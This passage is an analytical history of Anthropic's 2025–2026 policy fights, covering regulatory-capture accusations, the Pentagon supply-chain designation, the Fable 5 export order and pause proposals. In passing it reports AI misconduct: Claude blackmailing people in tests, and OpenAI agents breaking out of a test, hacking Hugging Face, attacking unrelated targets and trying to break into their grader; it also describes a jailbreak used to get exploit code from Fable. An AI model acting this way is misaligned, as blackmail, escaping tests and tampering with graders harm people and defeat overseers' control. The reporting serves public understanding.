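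For now, he wanted rules to be as simple and light as possible, beginning with transparency laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He thought there was a decent chance that governments would eventually need to do much more, but only with stronger evidence of a specific danger. He wrote that Anthropic had helped craft these laws as well as supporting them, a larger role than endorsing a finished bill. In a footnote he repeated his October claim, which is not quite accurate, that SB 53 exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue.

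He ruled out stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, because other companies and authoritarian countries would continue. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible. If the United States kept chips from China for a few years, democracies could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. His safety plan therefore depended on the export controls that Nvidia was fighting. He wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, but he gave no probability.

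### Too much like marketing, or too mild

Kahn wrote in Fortune that the essay was as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a call to action. Many of the precautions that make Claude safer also make it more reliable, which business customers want. Amodei also repeatedly mentioned Claude's constitution, the document of values Anthropic uses in training, which sets Claude apart from its competitors. Kahn did not think this made Amodei insincere.

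Parts of the essay would make poor advertising. Amodei described his company's product blackmailing people in tests. He ranked AI companies among the actors most likely to misuse AI to gain power, and warned that these companies could use their products to brainwash customers. He also argued for higher taxes on extreme wealth, possibly aimed at AI companies. He said that he and his cofounders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

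Kahn's check of an earlier forecast is more damaging. In early 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but the figure at most other businesses was about 20 to 40 percent. Amodei may expect the rest of the world to change as fast as his own company, which would be an honest mistake but still make his warnings too urgent. Journalists can also add to the urgency. Kahn reported that Amodei said AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, but Amodei had written only that it could.

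People more worried about AI than Amodei were angrier about the essay than Fortune was. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz called the essay good in many respects but objected to "doomerism" as a slur. He also rejected Amodei's history of the backlash because he thought people with power and money had organized most of it, and he singled out Marc Andreessen. The record from 2023 partly supports him. That May, Amodei signed a sober, one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and Andreessen attacked AI pessimists a week later anyway. But Mowshowitz conceded overreach, including the open letter calling for a pause and some bills that would have covered models that were too small.

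Mowshowitz also thought Amodei was wrong to write that the pessimists' argument assumes an AI obsessed with one narrow goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, replied that the number of goals makes no difference. An AI that wants paperclips and staples has as much use for power as one that wants only paperclips. Amodei also doubted that real models pursue their goals so systematically, which is harder to answer by argument. Mowshowitz expects them to do so as they become more capable.

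Another critic he quoted, Harlan Stewart, accused AI companies of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart thinks a developer should have to show that its project will not destroy the world, whereas Amodei asks for strong evidence of danger before governments impose heavy rules. Amodei's standard is sensible for most products, because companies can recall them, but much less reassuring when nobody could undo the failure.

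Mowshowitz complains that Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" when he means that AI might take over and kill everyone, and that this makes the warning easy for officials to ignore. While some critics accused Anthropic of frightening people for gain, others accused it of playing down the danger to look reasonable.

### Huang on executives who go to governments

Jensen Huang returned to the subject in January on the podcast *No Priors*. He said well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". When 90 percent of the messaging is about the end of the world, he said, it scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* quoted him asking why PhDs and chief executives were describing dystopian futures to governments "to create regulations to suffocate startups". He also acknowledged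 that people on that side were saying many sensible things.

According to TechSpot, Huang said that no company should ask governments for more AI regulation, because chief executives who do so have conflicting motives and are "advocating for themselves". He named nobody, though TechSpot thought he meant Amodei. Accounts differ on whether Huang himself alleged regulatory capture. PC Gamer wrote that Elad Gil, one of the hosts, raised it and that Huang said he didn't know. A Business Insider story on Slashdot reported that Huang cited it himself.

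Huang was right that executives who ask for regulation have their own interests, but so do executives who ask for less. His rule would silence Anthropic on safety laws while leaving Nvidia free to lobby against export controls. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* agreed that regulatory capture is a real risk, but noted that Huang's net worth had grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began.

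His claim about investment also fits poorly with Anthropic's experience. Amodei wrote that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it spoke out for regulation and export controls. Nvidia itself had agreed to invest in Anthropic.

By spring Huang was more charitable about the motives of people who warn of an AI apocalypse. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said that they are trying to be helpful but that their predictions backfire and might, for example, persuade graduates not to become software engineers when the country needs more of them. He also blamed chief executives who assume they know everything.

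### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon had used Claude in military operations since 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this sequence, based on a later court opinion.

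Amodei's essay, published a month earlier, explains why he thought a promise to obey the law was not enough. He thought the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. This used to be fairly harmless because nobody could sort through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out which citizens were disloyal. A contract that permits every lawful use would permit that too, unless Congress changed the law. He was less absolute about autonomous weapons because they have legitimate uses in defending democracies, but he feared they would let a handful of people command an army without anyone else's cooperation.

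Hegseth also had a serious argument. The elected president and Congress decide how the military may fight, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has some power over national defense, though nobody elected Amodei. But the department could protect itself against that by buying from someone else.

Trump and Hegseth went much further on February 27, when Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Neither cited any legal authority, according to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), a law firm's advice to contractors. In a post that Anthropic attached to its *Petition for Review* (2026), Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company and said that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to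 six months.

Both men gave ideological reasons for the decision. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", as Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism".

These labels resemble the ones Sacks used in October, but both of Anthropic's limits addressed what people in government could do with AI that works as intended, rather than the risk of AI causing human extinction. The refusal also doesn't fit a strategy of regulatory capture, since Anthropic was not asking for a rule that would bind anyone else, and its competitors were free to take the Pentagon's business.

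Anthropic's supporters in court are further evidence that the two disputes were separate. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the libertarian Cato Institute, several technology trade associations, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, an opponent of SB 1047, also signed one. People who disliked Anthropic's ideas about regulation could still object to how the government was treating it.

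### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters on March 4, each designating the company under a different law. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and did so on March 9. One case went to Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, and the other to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. Her opinion, quoted in Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026), cited officials' use of "arrogant" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" as signs that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing its contracting position in the press. The department's records listed the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. Lin wrote that if the military was worried about its chain of command, it "could just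 stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on its free-speech claim without a trial. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking to work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

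Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The court weighed possible financial harm to one company against the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted a post in which Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling a victory for military readiness. He argued that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, an argument that, unlike Hegseth's post, was not about altruism or wokeness.

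At the May 19 hearing, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao were more sympathetic to the government. They raised the government's concern that Claude is opaque, and Katsas said AI would be totally different in three months.

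Anthropic makes those points itself. Clark had called AI systems unpredictable in his speech, and Amodei wrote in January that they are "difficult to control". There is no sign that the judges relied on either statement. But telling the public that nobody fully understands its product makes it harder for Anthropic to argue in court that the military has nothing to worry about.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. Henderson dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*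 (2026) reported. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive. While the ruling stood, Anthropic remained subject to this designation, though it had defeated the other.

### What the October assurances were worth

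In his October statement, Amodei had cited Anthropic's defense work as proof that the company was on the administration's side. Four months later, the administration was canceling Anthropic's contracts. The assurances gave the company no visible political protection. The defense work left it more exposed, since Hegseth had terms to reject only because Anthropic's product was in military systems.

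In January Amodei was still confident that speaking out was safe. He wrote that many people had warned him it could lead to unfavorable treatment, and he responded by pointing to Anthropic's rising valuation. The valuation showed that investors were not worried, but it was little evidence of what the government might do. In March Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, possibly far more than its $200 million Pentagon agreement. Anthropic made this estimate itself for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to aim high.

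Anthropic's record of cooperation did help its case with Lin. She noted that the Pentagon had vetted the company rigorously and had praised it as a partner until it raised its concerns in public, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). That history made the sudden fear of sabotage look like a pretext. The work and the vetting persuaded her, and both would have been on record even if Amodei had not published a statement about them.

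The refusal is some of the best evidence that Anthropic will lose business for its principles. It gave up government work to keep two restrictions that did not hinder its competitors. It may have hoped to gain a reputation for integrity, but a cynical firm could have kept the contracts and still published an essay about surveillance.

### Mythos and a partial thaw

David Sacks, Anthropic's most prominent accuser, left his post as White House AI czar in March. His departure did not end the Pentagon dispute, which Hegseth and his under secretary, Emil Michael, were handling.

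Relations with the White House improved somewhat in April because of Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Such a model is useful to a government and dangerous in the wrong hands, and it led to new talks at the White House, which months of essays and assurances had not done. Amodei's January essay had mentioned cyberattacks only briefly, because he thought they were less likely to kill people than biological weapons and easier to defend against.

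The talks did not settle the contract dispute. According to Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, the Pentagon reaffirmed on June 3 that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. The company challenged that decision too.

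## From disclosure rules to mandatory testing and a way to pause (June to August 2026)

On June 4, 2026, the day after the Pentagon reaffirmed that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, the company published a report on how much of its own research Claude was doing and said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. Within about a week, Amodei also asked for a federal law that would let the government block dangerous models. On June 12, the Commerce Department used an existing law to force Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, off the market.

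In 2025 Anthropic had asked for little more than disclosure. It was now asking for an approval regime, which gave critics much stronger grounds for accusing it of regulatory capture.

### Claude's part in building Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help. They wrote that no system could do this yet and that it was not inevitable, but might come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

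Most of their evidence came from inside Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measured quantity and not quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that a new model, Mythos Preview, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Favaro and Clark thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

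Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In a separate project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

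The evidence that Claude can decide what to research is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, and the judge in this test was Anthropic's own model.

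### A pause that depends on everyone else

Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that safety research and institutions could keep up, but they did not ask anyone to stop. Anthropic expected to use such an option if other leading developers did too and each could verify that the others had slowed down.

They said this would be hard because several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead. Someone would also have to decide what triggers a pause and what ends it. They argued that if one lab paused alone, the main effect would be to put a different lab in front.

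Critics noticed the report's timing. On June 1, three days before it came out, The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Reuters asked the company about the timing of the policy proposals that followed and got no response, according to The Star's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Tom's Hardware questioned whether the report was bluster, noting that Anthropic had called Mythos too powerful to release publicly a few weeks earlier and was now suggesting a pause while teaching its AI to build itself.

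The suspicion is reasonable, because the figures that make the warning alarming are also evidence to investors that Anthropic's engineers have become far more productive. A pause is unlikely to appeal to those investors, though, since people who buy shares in a fast-growing company want it to keep growing. But in June, offering to pause committed Anthropic to very little, because it would have to act only if its competitors did, under a verification system that did not exist. A pause that froze every lab in place would also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead.

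### What Anthropic wanted from Congress

Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why disclosure was no longer enough. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws would probably have missed the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore backed transparency rules such as SB 53 to gather evidence. He thought Mythos Preview had now provided that evidence. The model had found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks, and he expected biological risks to follow.

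He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. The proposal published with the essay, the Advanced AI Framework, covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that makes any of the other three worse. Anthropic (2026) wrote it as a policy outline, not a bill.

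| | SB 53 | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Computing operations used in training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Company size for the main duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Required within six months of the law's enactment |
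| Power to stop a model | None | Several options, including a ban on further releases |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Rise with global revenue and repeated violations |

Under the proposal, each covered company would hire at least one evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review. To stop companies from picking a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

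Anthropic was less definite about who could block a model. It suggested that an agency could act if a company had not published the required documents, if its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the company's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Congress could require the agency to go to court first, and could forbid it from acting on its own estimate of the risk.

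Anthropic's outline is milder than the comparison with the FAA suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, but a company could release a model without prior approval, and the agency would step in only after finding a violation. It is still an approval regime, because the government could stop later releases.

Amodei again described AI's benefits alongside his warnings. He wanted drug regulators to prepare for a large number of better medicines, for instance by deciding in advance when an AI simulation could replace an animal test. To help workers, he suggested wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and perhaps eventually a tax-funded universal basic income. He said people were worried because the risks were real, and he rejected the popular industry view that AI needed "better marketing".

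Amodei offered drug regulation as a model for AI, but the section on medicine weakens that analogy. In it, he complained that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the system, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. An AI regulator could become just as slow, and large companies can best afford expensive proof of safety, as Peltzman argued about drugs.

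### The order that took Fable off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable has strong safeguards and was intended for the general public. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

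Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export either model to any country or to give any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was, according to the wording published by News Times (2026). This included its own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone. It later explained that it couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time. Its other models stayed available.

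Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its biggest investors. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to White House officials and that the president agreed with him. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, cited reports that the White House was worried about China getting access.

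Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, weaker models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. For similar reasons, more than 100 independent security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He neither confirmed nor denied Jassy's role. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler called the restrictions a step toward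 objective standards for the whole government.

Lutnick based the order on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely over the internet was not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's legal authority.

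Commerce partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos on June 26 and ended the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

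### Did Anthropic's warnings cause the order?

An administration official told Politico that a company can't tell everyone its product might destroy the world and then expect the government not to get involved. Kahn (2026), who relayed the remark in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, thought officials relished the chance to punish Anthropic for its earlier statements. David Sacks, who had left his White House job but still advised the president on technology, said on his podcast that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 companies without consulting officials, although Amodei had described it as a cybersecurity weapon, according to Shortform's (2026) summary. One of the companies was a South Korean telecom firm with suspected ties to China.

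But the sequence of events points to a more immediate cause. Anthropic had been warning about Mythos since April, and the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch but didn't stop it. According to the Politico story that Kahn cites, the government acted within days of learning about the jailbreak, and only after Amodei had turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him that refusing was a bad decision. *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak.

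OpenAI's experience suggests that a powerful model could attract government attention even without a history of conflict like Anthropic's. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, as the government had requested before the launch. OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do. Anthropic, by contrast, received an order after its launch. Kahn attributed much of the difference in treatment to politics. OpenAI's president was the largest donor to a pro-Trump political committee, and Anthropic had hired several former Biden officials.

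The warnings probably made the order easier to justify. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for claiming a security risk, and Anthropic had publicized those abilities more than anyone. The warnings also made it awkward for the company to call this jailbreak trivial. But there is no good evidence that the warnings alone would have led to the order. A company that had kept quiet could have faced the same demand once Amazon reported the problem.

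The episode also tested whether Anthropic meant what it had said about blocking models. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Lutnick's order, a private letter to one company, fell short of that. Yet under the strictest version of Anthropic's proposal, the agency could act on a dangerous model only if the developer or its evaluator had found the danger, and Amazon was neither. If outside researchers discovered a serious flaw and the developer played it down, the agency would have to wait for an evaluator to agree.

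### A stronger case for capture

In 2023, Sacks warned on his podcast that the leading labs would push for rules only they could follow. That was a poor description of SB 53, but it fits the June proposal better. At the end of June, Kahn reported that Sacks had repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In August, Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state driver's license offices notorious for their lines. Fortune responded in a headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

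The answers to the four questions cleared Anthropic of most of the charge over SB 1047 and SB 53, but they are less favorable to it on the June proposal. State legislators and advocacy groups started those two bills, whereas Anthropic wrote the June proposal itself, and Amodei said the company intended to back it with substantial money.

The costs would also be harder for a smaller company to bear. If evaluations, security and staff cost $100 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on them, while one that had just passed $500 million would spend about 20 percent. A delay in selling a model, which no transparency rule can impose, could do more harm than these costs. Anthropic kept selling all its older models during the almost three weeks when Fable was unavailable, but a young company with only one model would have had nothing to sell.

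Anthropic might also gain an advantage from the design of the tests, because whoever invents the methods will influence what counts as safe. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a federal plan that OpenAI had published and found that it relied on evaluation methods that did not exist yet. Anthropic's plan has a similar gap, since the company admits that there is no mature industry of independent evaluators. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and offered to supply tests that the government could apply to every developer. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, and the companies invited others to join, but Anthropic had already used the same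 criteria to call Amazon's discovery minor.

There may be an innocent reason for this, since few people outside the labs know how to run such tests and a regulator would need the labs' help. But theorists of regulatory capture worry about this kind of dependence.

Anthropic's best reply is its plan's size threshold. At the prices used earlier for SB 53, training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so a threshold based on computing power alone would cover many start-ups. But Anthropic's plan also requires a company to have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on research. The start-up in the SB 53 example, with $50 million in revenue, would have no duties under the plan unless its research spending reached $1 billion a year, though it would keep its duties under California law. The efficient company with $2 billion in revenue, which escaped SB 53, would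 be covered. The likely losers are therefore companies that have just become large enough to threaten the leaders, and a few very well-funded labs that sell little.

Independent evaluators are a weaker reply. They would make it harder for Anthropic to grade its own work, but the company would still choose and pay its evaluator unless Congress adopted the optional safeguards such as random assignment and a common fund. If only a few organizations qualified, a newcomer might also have to wait behind the large labs for an evaluation.

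Some parts of the proposal are hard to explain as self-interest. Anthropic wrote that complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under other laws. It also said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the proposal, and then only on the matters that law covered. An incumbent seeking protection would normally want immunity and a single national rule. Anthropic also wanted to give more power to a government that had just declared it a security risk.

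CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills that mirror industry practice had become law, while the strictest had stalled. A company that wanted only rules it already followed could have stopped after backing the transparency laws, which were passing anyway.

### Open-weight models

In July Sacks said that Anthropic wanted to suppress competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The same month other companies signed a public letter supporting open weights, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic published its own position three days later. According to Willison (2026), Amodei repeated his fears about authoritarian governments, cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation of other companies' models. Anthropic said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

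The June proposal is consistent with that denial, since it contains no such ban and no special rule for open weights. But two of its general rules would be much harder for an open-weight developer to meet. Covered companies would have to protect their model weights from theft, which makes little sense for a company that gives them away. The agency would also consider a model's active safeguards when judging its risk. Anthropic can run classifiers on every request to Fable and add a new one when someone finds a jailbreak, but someone who downloads a model can leave the classifier out.

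Two models with identical abilities could therefore get different results, with the closed one passing and the open one failing. That would help Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. It might also be the right result, because a model that can help design a pathogen is more dangerous when nobody can supervise its use. So this effect can't show whether Anthropic is protecting the public or its market. The size thresholds do least to address this part of the capture charge, because a large company such as Meta would still be covered. If Meta stopped releasing powerful open models, the small firms that build on them would lose out, even though the law exempts them.

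The rule would also be less effective against foreign models. An American agency could block an American company's open model, but it couldn't recall a Chinese one that people had already downloaded. To constrain Chinese developers, Amodei relied on chip export controls and limits on distillation.

### The employees' statement

On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace that research deliberately, but they did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

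The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the list. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) counted 1,273 verified signatories, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Senior signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the signatories were requesting tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary.

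The signatories explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this problem a prisoner's dilemma. As a made-up example, suppose two labs each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab scores more points by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

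Inspections can change this. If the labs agree to slow down and inspectors catch cheating with probability d, after which both labs race, a lab that cheats can expect 4(1 − d) + 2d points, or 4 − 2d. That is less than the 3 points for keeping the agreement if d is more than one half. But if racing alone is worth 10 points instead of 4, because the winner gets a lasting lead, inspectors have to catch cheating more than seven times in eight.

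The signatures are good evidence that Anthropic wasn't alone in wanting a way to slow down, and that its fears weren't a trick to hurt its closest competitors. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. But Andreessen's original charge was about a cartel of big companies, and support from several big companies doesn't refute that. Businesses that agree to limit their output are doing what cartels do, whatever their reasons. Many of the signatories probably also own shares in their employers.

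The signatures from Mistral AI and Hugging Face employees are more helpful, because both companies depend on open models and would have a lot to lose from rules written to suit the closed labs. The employees signed for themselves, though, and their companies committed to nothing. The statement also left open who would decide when to slow down and which developers would have to.

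## The call for a slowdown and the campaign against it (September to December 2026)

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. He had rejected a substantial slowdown in January, and the employees' statement he signed in July had asked only for the means to pace AI research. President Trump dismissed the danger from AI as a "hoax", David Sacks accused the labs of wanting to form a cartel, and a Trump political adviser wrote a memo that put Amodei at the foundation of effective altruism.

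### A resignation at Anthropic

Four days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He now accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence, an AI more capable than humans. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* also reported his claim that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

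This is useful evidence against the fearmongering charge. Coxon had worked at both labs and was leaving the industry, so he had little reason to advertise their products. But he was one employee, and his colleagues could all sincerely believe something false.

His account helps Anthropic against critics who think the fear is an act, but it makes the company's conduct harder to defend, because it raises the question of why the staff do this work if they really think it might kill everyone within four years. Amodei usually answers that less careful companies or authoritarian governments would otherwise get there first. Coxon had heard that answer as an insider and still thought neither company was acting responsibly.

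### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei had written about AI's benefits and risks in separate essays, in 2024 and January 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he discussed the benefits first and the risks straight after. He repeated that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years and again mentioned his father's death. He added that he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier. He also noted that Anthropic's advocacy had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

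Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. He wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

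The Hugging Face incident is better evidence than most of what Anthropic had cited before, because it happened to another company, outside any planned test. The forecast is much less certain, because Amodei has previously overestimated how quickly changes at his own company would reach everyone else, as Fortune found when it checked his prediction about AI-written code.

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first proposed one, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, models were capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers could learn from, and an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

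This argument was missing from *Machines of Loving Grace*. By the rough calculation applied to that essay, a year's delay is worthwhile over 50 years only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. Amodei gave no figure, but a great reduction would exceed two points if the risk starts at 10 percent and couldn't if it starts at 1 percent.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
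2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

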